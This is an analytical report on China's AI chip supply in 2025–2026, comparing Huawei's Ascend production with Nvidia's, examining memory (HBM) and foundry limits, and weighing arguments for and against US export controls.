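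Huawei was probably outselling Nvidia within China by late 2026. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of 1.5 million chips a year and an assumed average price of $16,000, the launch price of a 910B, Huawei would sell $6 billion of Ascend chips in a quarter. Nvidia's $2.4 billion, from before its shipments stopped, would then be 29 per cent of the two companies' combined sales. These figures leave out other Chinese chipmakers and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. A company could train its models on Blackwell chips in Malaysia and run them on Huawei chips in China, and figures for the Chinese market would include only the Huawei chips.

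### Why developers chose Nvidia

A developer may choose Nvidia because its chips are better designed, because its software works better, or because Huawei's Ascend chips are unavailable. Some developers also worry about the law, since the US government treats the use of Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world as a possible violation of its export controls. Price is a less likely reason, because Blablová and Rahman calculate that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered about the same peak speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100.

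ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered Nvidia's H20 in large numbers even though it has less than half of the 910B's peak 16-bit speed, so they can't have wanted it for superior arithmetic. The H20 has faster memory, which helps when a model generates answers, and it runs CUDA programs without changes. The companies could also get more H20s than 910Bs. Their orders are partial evidence that better-designed computing units aren't needed to explain a preference for Nvidia.

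A shortage of Ascend chips can't fully explain DeepSeek's choice of Nvidia chips for V3 either. About 5,400 Ascend 910Bs would have matched the peak speed of its 2,048 H800s, or 10,800 if they had achieved only half of Nvidia's utilization. Huawei made about 200,000 in 2024, so even the higher number would have been about 5 per cent of that year's output. Many developers were competing for these chips, and Blablová and Rahman write that the supply was fragmented and had a high defect rate. But a company as important as DeepSeek could probably have obtained that share. The shortage would be a serious obstacle to a training run with 100,000 chips or more.

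Training records alone rarely separate the explanations, because a developer that picks Nvidia gets the design, the software and TSMC's manufacturing together. More specific observations could do so:

| Observation | What it would point to |
|---|---|
| A training run fails on certain Ascend chips and succeeds once engineers replace them | Defects in manufacturing |
| The same fault appears on all Ascend chips of one type, whichever foundry made them, and new software doesn't remove it | Chip design |
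| The same Ascend chips complete a run after a software update that they could not complete before | Software |
| Developers move pre-training to Ascend as soon as they can buy enough chips, with little loss of speed | Earlier shortage of Ascend chips |
| Developers with plenty of Ascend chips and no legal worries still pay more to train on Nvidia's | Design, software or reliability, but not availability |

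The Shenzhen team's threefold gain on unchanged 910Cs suggests that software was a limit, though it covers only post-training. The new American rule and Nvidia's halt may soon provide more evidence, since laboratories that trained on rented chips will have to find others. DeepSeek's site in Inner Mongolia would have about 40 times the peak speed of the V3 cluster. If DeepSeek begins to pre-train models there, the design of the Ascend chips can't have kept it on Nvidia. If it lacks Nvidia chips and still uses the site only for inference, a shortage of Ascend chips will be a much weaker explanation than it is now for why DeepSeek doesn't pre-train on them.

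## Production estimates and the scarcest input

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Outsiders estimate the number from what its suppliers can deliver, and their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000. The same calculations suggest which part runs out first.

### From wafers to finished chips

Estimating the number of Ascend logic dies requires four numbers: SMIC's wafer capacity, the share that goes to Ascend, the number of dies on a wafer, and the yield. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They think Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month.

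Those 20,000 wafers a month would hold about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. At the yields of 18 to 39 per cent calculated earlier for SMIC, 290,000 to 620,000 of them would work. A year's production would be enough for 1.7 to 3.7 million chips with two dies each.

Estimating high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production requires a similar calculation, with an extra step for stacking losses, because one bad die or joint can ruin a stack of eight or twelve dies. Packaging then causes further losses. The scarcest part limits the number of finished chips. Estimates must also allow for delays, and Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and completing the AI chip that uses it.

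The analyst multiplies these numbers together, so small errors compound. If four of them are each 20 per cent too high, the estimate is about twice the true figure.

### Why the figures for 2025 differ

| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | 200,000 | AI chips that China would make, forecast in June |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's planned production |
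| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Finished Ascend chips, including those with TSMC dies, forecast in September |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Finished Ascend chips, estimated after the end of the year |

The estimates may differ partly because they count different chips. A forecast of what China can make might leave out chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies and Korean memory, while the two higher estimates include them. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls, so it had a reason to present them as effective.

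Confusion between dies and chips widens the range of estimates. The 805,000 chips in Patel and colleagues' estimate include 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. If the rest were 910Bs with one die each, Huawei used about 1.46 million dies. That nearly matches the 1.5 million dies in the SemiAnalysis assessment that McGuire cites, so the two estimates differ in how many chips Huawei could finish from about the same number of dies.

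McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues gives a similar number, 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026 and only for chips with Chinese-made memory. McGuire may have used an older assessment or attached the number to the wrong year. He also describes 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

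Estimates for 2024 differ almost as much. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips, mostly 910Bs, while Blablová and Rahman's estimate was 200,000 910Bs.

The higher figures for 2025 are more convincing because they fit the known supply of memory and dies. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI takes important inputs from SemiAnalysis. Huawei has published one actual count, in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), which says customers had deployed over 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs by September 2026. If each is a full system with 384 of the 910C chips, Huawei had made at least 384,000 of those chips by then, but the count doesn't show how many it made in 2025.

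### Wafers from SMIC or memory

McGuire emphasizes the factories most. He argues that SMIC can't make chips with a process better than 7 nm and that China's advanced capacity is very limited compared with TSMC's. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI think that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out first. Patel and colleagues calculate that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made nearly 1.2 million chips in 2025 and over 5 million in 2026.

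These numbers depend on a forecast of what SMIC can produce, and Huawei's past output doesn't confirm it. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei needed roughly 2 million dies for the chips it finished in 2024 and 2025, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC had supplied 2.9 million through Sophgo, so its dies could have been enough for both years even if SMIC made none, as McGuire suspects. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025 alone. If it did, most of them must have gone into storage.

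The Ascend 950 is a better test because it depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Each has two logic dies, so Huawei needs 2.14 million working dies, or about 2.7 million if a fifth of the packages fail. A wafer holds roughly 140 dies of this size. At a yield of 35 per cent, SMIC would have to process about 4,500 wafers a month, or 8 per cent of its estimated capacity. Even at a yield of 15 per cent, it would need less than 20 per cent of that capacity.

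This calculation suggests that memory is the scarcer input, but SMIC's 60,000 wafers a month include those made on its older 7 nm process, while the 950 uses the newer N+3. If SMIC can make only a small share of those wafers on N+3, and Huawei's phone chips take some of that share, logic dies could still be scarce.

SMIC's capacity is also growing despite the controls. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American equipment rules six months later or not at all, so Chinese companies can place large orders in the meantime. Huawei is building its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

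Patel and colleagues report that Chinese trade negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not for access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is indirect evidence that HBM is what China lacks most, since the negotiators may have asked for what they thought they could get.

McGuire's argument is stronger for the speed of each chip than for the number of chips. A shortage of HBM and a weak manufacturing process can limit Huawei's total computing power at the same time.

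### The stock of foreign memory

Patel and colleagues report that Chinese companies had acquired roughly 13 million HBM stacks by the end of 2024, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The US government announced its memory controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks that month.

Epoch AI estimates how much was left for 2026:

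1. Huawei received 80 per cent of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain 6.1 million stacks.
3. With a packaging yield of 80 per cent, Huawei used up 7.6 million stacks to make them.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

The 80 per cent share in the first step is an assumption. If Huawei received the entire stock, it could have made another 260,000 910Cs.

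Smuggling added to China's HBM supply. Patel and colleagues found that two Asian distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, had sent China non-functional chips that buyers wanted only for the HBM attached to them. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but other routes may exist.

### CXMT's expansion and its other customers

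CXMT had capacity for about 250,000 memory wafers a month in 2025. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates that it used only 5,000 a month for HBM at the end of that year, and that it will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT therefore has enough wafers but has to install equipment for stacking memory and learn to use it well. Patel and colleagues note that it can still buy machines for making the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and that the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are also building stacking capacity.

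Recent reports suggest that the expansion is difficult. In October 2026, two people told Reuters that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at the market leader, SK Hynix (published in The Standard as *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*). CXMT would therefore get less than half as many good parts as SK Hynix from the same number of wafers. One of the two people also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

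CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* (Tom's Hardware) calls this stage risk production, meaning that a company starts before fully proving the process, and says mass production could follow in 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) says that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume as of 25 November 2026. Huawei is nevertheless shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the manufacturer.

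Huawei will also have to share CXMT's output. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

Cambricon's next chip, the 690, would use a lot of memory. Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* cites the broker Guohai Securities as saying that the chip has 196 gigabytes of HBM3, two logic dies and a 16-bit speed of over 700 TFLOPS. The broker also says mass production began in early 2026, although Cambricon has not formally launched the chip.

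Cunningham estimated that Cambricon shipped 142,000 chips in 2025. That many 690s would contain about 28 million gigabytes of HBM, more than the 23 million gigabytes of Chinese-made HBM in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. The 690 has about a third less peak speed per gigabyte than the version of the Ascend 950DT that Epoch AI assumes. Giving Cambricon a larger share of the HBM would therefore lower China's total peak computing power, though a large memory helps a chip run big models.

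### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production separately for each source of memory. A 950 counts as 0.51 H100-equivalents because it reaches 1,000 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, while the H100 reaches 1,979. A 910C counts as 0.76, based on its 16-bit speed. The last column of the table below uses these values.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
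| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stock of foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, or 3.8 per cent of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. At the extremes of its confidence intervals, the share would be at most 6 per cent. The number of Huawei chips matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026, and the number of 950PRs comes from a press report about Huawei's plans.

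Smuggling is the most speculative part of the estimate. Epoch AI treats CoAsia and Faraday's revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80 per cent of the memory to Huawei. But people in the industry say HBM on the grey market costs several times the price outside China. If buyers paid $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean a third as much memory.

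The estimate for Chinese-made HBM depends heavily on timing. If CXMT started 30,000 HBM wafers every month of 2026, it would start 360,000 that year. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches this rate only in December, and it excludes wafers started too late to become finished chips in 2026. Together, these assumptions reduce the estimated number of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would be at the full rate all year.

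A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had forecast a similar supply of Chinese HBM. They expected 2 million stacks in 2026, or about 32 million gigabytes if each stack holds 16 gigabytes. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate require about 29 million gigabytes, including packaging losses. Patel and colleagues also forecast fewer than a million Huawei chips, which was too low by Epoch AI's estimate, mainly because Huawei built half of its chips without HBM. They had mentioned slower memory as an option but considered it unsuitable for leading language models.

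Changing one assumption at a time gives an idea of how firm the result is:

| Change to the estimate for 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| No smuggled HBM in 2025 or 2026 | 730,000 | 3.2% |
| No Chinese-made HBM in time for 2026 | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| Half as many 950PRs | 690,000 | 3.0% |
| Huawei received the whole foreign stock | 1,080,000 | 4.7% |

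The second change may be close to the truth if Downing is right that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. It would reduce the number of Huawei's chips by 16 per cent but its share by only half a percentage point.

### Memory supply and computing power per gigabyte

Epoch AI also calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's 2026 output would fall to the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs that use this memory. Nvidia's output would then have nearly 200 times as much total peak computing power. Epoch AI attributes this gap to Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips providing 2.7 times as much peak computing power per gigabyte.

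This comparison leaves out the 950PR, whose slower memory could also come from China. If it does, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory of any type would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's. The ratio of 200 measures China's weakness in HBM more than its ability to make AI chips with its own memory.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2028 and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which would give it about 100 times as much computing power in total. It concludes that Huawei's main problem will shift from memory supply to chip performance.

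However, most of the increase from 2.7 to 9 comes from changes in how much memory each chip has. In 2026, Nvidia's average chip is about 7.7 times as fast as a 950DT but only 2.7 times as fast per gigabyte, so it must have nearly three times as much memory (about 275 gigabytes against 96). For 2028, Epoch AI compares a Rubin Ultra at 38 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic with an Ascend 960 at about 4 PFLOPS, so the speed ratio rises only to 9.5. But Epoch AI assumes the Rubin Ultra has 256 gigabytes, and its ratio of 9 implies that Huawei's chips have almost as much. Huawei would be using its larger supply of memory to give each chip more.

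Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory the Rubin Ultra will have, and reports range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte. If the chip's speed stayed the same, a terabyte would reduce Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory from a factor of 9 to about 2.3.

To see how much of this advantage could come from design, we can divide it into three parts: the area of logic silicon per gigabyte of memory, transistor density, and the speed obtained from each transistor. The table uses two 800 mm² logic dies for each Nvidia chip. The 960's logic area is unknown, so the table has two cases for 2028.

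| Nvidia's advantage in | 2026 | 2028, if the 960 has as much silicon as the 950 | 2028, if the 960 has twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic silicon per gigabyte | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Transistor density | 1.15–2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Speed per transistor | 3.4–1.9 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 | 9 |

Density is due to the manufacturing process. It ranges from 1.15 to 2.0 in 2026 because Nvidia sells two generations of chips that year, the B300 and Rubin. Silicon per gigabyte depends on packaging, yields and product planning. Huawei does better on this measure in 2026 because its 950DT has more silicon per gigabyte than Nvidia's chips.

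Speed per transistor is the only part of the gap that design could fully explain, and it accounts for a factor of roughly two to five. Some of that factor may come from TSMC's better transistors, as in the earlier comparison with the B300. Huawei may compare worse with Nvidia on this measure in 2028 than in 2026. If HiSilicon doubles the 960's speed only by doubling its silicon, speed per transistor will not improve, while Nvidia will have moved to the Rubin architecture.

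Huawei's chips, by contrast, provide slightly more memory bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's in 2026, so the 71-fold gap in total bandwidth comes entirely from the shortage of HBM. By 2028 the total gap shrinks to 32-fold, even though Nvidia then has 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte. The supply of memory therefore remains the larger problem throughout for generating answers, which depends mainly on bandwidth.

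### Faster chips or more chips

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 also allow simple what-if calculations. Huawei's average chip is worth 0.59 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is worth 3.9.

| Change | Calculation, in millions of H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 0.59 = 0.88 | 3.8% |
| Designs 50% faster on the same silicon and memory | 0.88 × 1.5 = 1.32 | 5.7% |
| Nvidia's number of chips, Huawei's average chip | 5.9 × 0.59 = 3.5 | 15% |
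| Huawei's number of chips, Nvidia's average chip | 1.5 × 3.9 = 5.9 | 25% |

Only the first change isolates design, and a 50 per cent gain would be exceptional without better transistors or a larger chip. If HiSilicon instead closed the whole gap in speed per transistor, and design explained all of it, Huawei would reach 7 to 13 per cent of Nvidia's output, based on the 2026 values for that gap (1.9 to 3.4). Huawei would still gain more from producing as many chips as Nvidia.

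Giving Huawei Nvidia's average chip would remove most of the manufacturing constraints along with any weakness in design, because that chip combines Nvidia's design with TSMC's process, large dies at good yields, and almost 300 gigabytes of HBM. The last row therefore doesn't separate the effect of better design from that of better manufacturing, although it seems to favour better chips over more chips.

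If Huawei's supply of HBM is held fixed, its estimated output falls from 25 per cent of Nvidia's to 7 per cent. Its HBM chips of 2026 contain about 86 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for only 310,000 of Nvidia's average chips. Together with the 950PRs, these would amount to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate favours Huawei, because most of its HBM is too old for Nvidia's current chips.

Doubling Huawei's HBM supply would have nearly the same effect as a 50 per cent faster design. It would add about 490,000 H100-equivalents and raise the share to 6 per cent, provided SMIC could deliver another 1.5 million working logic dies and the packaging companies could assemble them. A 10 per cent faster design would help more than 10 per cent more HBM, which would not increase production of the 950PR and so would add less than 6 per cent to total output. HBM still matters more in practice because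 its supply can grow several-fold, while designs can't improve nearly as much on unchanged silicon.

More memory alone wouldn't let Huawei catch up with Nvidia, however. Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

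### Prices and Huawei's own account

Chip prices rose in 2026 as buyers competed for a limited supply. Three people cited in a September Reuters report (carried by The Standard as *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*) said Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. They said Cambricon had raised the price of the 690 by 20 to 30 per cent, and the smaller companies MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had made similar increases. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had announced no price rise.

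The new price of the 950DT is about $37,000. Epoch AI had assumed $20,000, a price at which the chip would match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,000, it costs nearly as much as a B300 but has half the bandwidth and less than a sixth of the 4-bit speed.

The people who spoke to Reuters blamed the cost of HBM. High grey-market prices support this explanation, since chip companies would be unlikely to pay several times the normal price for memory unless a lack of it kept them from finishing chips they could sell. But HBM explains only part of the shortage, because the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, also rose by about 30 per cent during the year, to more than 80,000 yuan. More expensive ordinary memory could explain that rise, as could customers buying the 950PR because they couldn't get a 950DT.

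Suppliers are also moving chips between customers. Iluvatar CoreX doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave up some chips it had reserved for its own use.

Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, told journalists in September 2026 that the company couldn't make enough AI chips to meet demand even in China, so it would not expand abroad on a large scale. Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线* (2026) reports that he expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's perhaps later. It also reports that leading Chinese laboratories now need clusters of about 200,000 chips to train their largest models. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill about one and a half such clusters.

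Xu also said that Huawei has no problem designing single chips but that domestic manufacturing still holds it back. He has an interest in saying so, because Huawei designs the chips and depends on other companies to make most of the parts. The price rises and DeepSeek's plans for the 950DT support his claim that demand exceeds supply. They can't confirm his claim about design, because customers with few alternatives would also queue for a chip with a mediocre design.

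## Whether China depends on Western hardware

The claim that Chinese AI depends on Western hardware rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Developing frontier AI takes a very large amount of computing power.
2. Chinese developers get much of their computing power from Nvidia chips.
3. Chinese chips can't replace Nvidia's soon.
4. Chinese frontier AI therefore depends on Western hardware.

Developers need computing power because of how they build AI models, regardless of who makes the chips. McGuire writes that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

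China's use of Nvidia chips is documented and can be established without judging anyone's design skill. Newer evidence also supports it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that data centres abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports on a study of leading Chinese open-weight models. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

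Only the claim about replacing Western hardware depends on how good Chinese chipmaking is. Chinese chips could be badly designed, the factories could make too few of them, or their software could be too immature. Any one of these would be enough to prevent replacement, so the argument doesn't assume that Chinese engineers are poor designers. The reason still matters because it affects how long the dependence lasts and which export controls prolong it.

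China's dependence on Western hardware is also a matter of degree. If Chinese developers lost a third of their computing power, the remaining two thirds would have to grow by half to make up the loss. That would take seven months if their computing power doubled every year, but nearly two years if it grew by 25 per cent a year.

### What happened after the rule of November 2026

The American rule on rented computing power is an early test of whether China depends on Western hardware. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its budget. Half of 30 billion yuan would buy up to 60,000 Ascend 950DT chips at Huawei's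 latest price, or about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production.

People familiar with the plans told Reuters that Chinese factories can't keep up with demand. Three of them expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026. If Chinese chips were plentiful but slow, companies would need more of them for the same work and might well spend more. The expected slowdown suggests that companies can't buy enough chips, though some may also be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

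Smaller developers are less able to adjust. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot AI's operations, who said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The person also said capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, is behind schedule with its next flagship model, partly because American AI companies have become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one.

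These reports support the claim that Chinese chips can't replace Nvidia's soon. But they are mostly forecasts from unnamed people, and they describe delays of months or a year.

### A chain of suppliers

"Western hardware" is a loose name for hardware made with American design, Taiwanese factories, Dutch lithography machines and mostly South Korean memory. Taiwan and South Korea are Western only in the sense that their companies follow American export rules.

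American companies are strongest in design. *Support Semiconductor Design* (Shivakumar et al., 2025) puts design at over half of the value added in chip production, and attributes half of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2023 to design work by companies based in the United States. But the research firm Yole Group, cited in *Chinese chipmakers thrive despite curbs* (Zhu, 2025), found that the United States had only 10 per cent of foundry capacity, while accounting for 57 per cent of demand for foundry wafers. China had 21 per cent of the capacity and 5 per cent of the demand.

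By that count, the United States depends on foreign factories more than China does. However, the count includes factories that make older, simpler chips, and those factories can't replace the few that make leading AI chips. The count also doesn't measure whether a country's factories depend on a single foreign machine.

Some Chinese designers recently lost access to the foreign factories that made their advanced chips, though their designs are as good as before. Until a rule of November 2026, they could order these chips without an individual American licence. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) explains that foundries must now presume that a large logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a controlled AI chip, and that a designer with a Chinese parent company can't overcome this presumption without American approval. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens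 China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC will halt some of these orders and mostly limit Chinese designers to 28 nm and 40 nm.

### Two mistaken inferences

To be independent of Western hardware, China has to manufacture advanced chips in large numbers as well as design them. Biren's BR100 had over three times the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 but never reached volume production. Shivakumar and colleagues similarly argue that Huawei may design very advanced chips but can't have them made in large numbers. Even if HiSilicon closed its gap with Nvidia in speed per transistor, Huawei's 2026 output would be at most 13 per cent of Nvidia's.

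Chinese developers' use of Nvidia chips does not prove that Chinese chip design is weak. A developer that needs 50,000 chips this year will buy them from whoever can deliver that many. Chinese buyers placed large orders for Nvidia's H20 even though Nvidia had slowed it down, which suggests that they may have reasons other than faster arithmetic for choosing Nvidia.

If Chinese developers depend on Nvidia, cutting them off will hurt them for a time, but American officials setting export policy also have to consider what that would cost American companies and how China would respond. McGuire, Jensen Huang and the engineer Rakesh Kumar disagree mainly about those effects.

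### McGuire's case for keeping the controls

McGuire argues that computing power is the only important part of AI in which the United States leads. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Export controls on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC at 7 nm, and controls on finished chips keep Chinese developers from making up the difference with imports.

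His production scenarios are meant to favour Huawei. Even if it made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 5 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's later estimates are 800,000 chips for 2025 and fewer than two million for 2026, so his generous scenario has held up well.

In response to Washington's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, McGuire calculated that three million of these chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The comparison is sound, since three million H200s would be 3.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. If four large Chinese companies had shared them equally, each could have filled a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest in the world at the time. Nvidia delivered far fewer than three million, so nobody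 knows what Chinese laboratories would have done with that many.

Chinese cloud companies spend a seventh as much on AI data centres as their American competitors, which he also attributes to a lack of chips. Reports that the Chinese companies may cut spending after losing access to Nvidia chips fit that explanation.

The main weakness in McGuire's case is the step from chips to AI models. He measures how the controls affect China's computing power, but they are meant to slow Chinese AI. If China is as strong in algorithms, talent and electricity as he says, these strengths may partly make up for the missing chips. He also can't tell from his figures how much of the gap the controls caused. Huawei would probably trail Nvidia in output even with unrestricted access to equipment, though by much less.

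### Whether controls speed up Chinese rivals

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued the opposite in 2025. Blablová and Rahman quote his claim that China was "right behind us". They report that he lobbied President Trump to allow exports, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion and that the United States needed the sales to keep its lead in AI. If Chinese chips were that close, withholding Nvidia's would gain the United States little and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

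Others without Nvidia's direct stake have made similar arguments. Zhu quotes the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, which concluded that "the US government is hastening" China's rise and called Huawei's Ascend chips a direct result of the restrictions. Zhu's article appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion. Shivakumar and colleagues, who favour more American support for chip design, also found that the controls had set off an unprecedented state-backed effort in China.

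The current shift in spending from Nvidia to Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and T-Head is good evidence for this view. A company that has lost its foreign supplier will accept a worse chip, and its payments will help the chipmaker improve the next one. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", but he also said all Chinese companies would rely on domestic chips in the longer run.

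However, the chip controls can't be the main reason for the Ascend line. Huawei released the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before Washington restricted Nvidia's sales, and Blablová and Rahman note that the Chinese government had already named hardware as a weak point in its 2017 AI plan. Huang's premise also looks doubtful, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

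Extra demand helps Chinese chipmakers grow faster only to the extent that they can use the money to make more chips. Export controls on finished chips raise demand for Chinese products, while controls on equipment and memory limit the supply. Washington would help Chinese chipmakers most by banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China while letting SMIC and CXMT buy any machine they wanted. With both kinds of control in place, much of the extra demand leads to higher prices and longer waits.

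China can still advance by buying foreign equipment that export controls do not cover, including most of the machines for stacking two layers of logic. Epoch AI reports that the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines for bonding dies directly onto wafers, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27 per cent in the first half of that year.

Nvidia's position has changed along with American politics. According to The Straits Times, the company had long fought for the right to sell more to China, but in November 2026 stopped its licensed shipments and set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Divisions within the US government also affect the rules. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of holding back tighter controls. President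 Trump defended the commerce secretary, it reports, by saying he hadn't wanted to damage relations with China.

### Whether advanced chips only lower costs

*China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025), a commentary in Fortune, disputes that advanced chips are needed at all. Kumar is a professor of computer engineering at the University of Illinois and has advised chip companies.

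Kumar argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, because a developer can do the same work with slower chips by using more of them. China can offset the extra cost with clever software, cheaper engineering and energy, and better connections between chips. Its power supply is growing fast enough to run less efficient data centres. Many uses of AI, such as medical image analysis and robotics, need only small models that run on chips China can make itself.

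He is right that more chips, each slower, can do the same work, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix. Zhipu's newest model, GLM-5.4, also partly supports his point about software. Zhipu says a new design lets the model, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

But Kumar's argument assumes that someone with enough money can always buy more chips. When memory is scarce, a higher price mostly affects who gets the existing chips, so the shortage limits total computing whatever Chinese companies are willing to pay. The argument is stronger over several years, because high prices encourage CXMT and others to build more capacity.

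He also suggested that the benefits of the largest models were levelling off, so future models might need fewer chips. But Zhipu's planned flagship, which has been delayed, has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. If Moonshot does have to wait twice as long between major releases, his claim that the controls "have barely slowed China down" will be hard to defend in Moonshot's case.

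### Keeping developers on American software

Another argument for exports is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing programs for CUDA, which would leave Huawei with fewer experienced users. The argument relies on users' feedback being valuable to a chip designer. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia's engineers use feedback from leading laboratories to improve the architecture of the next chips as well as the software.

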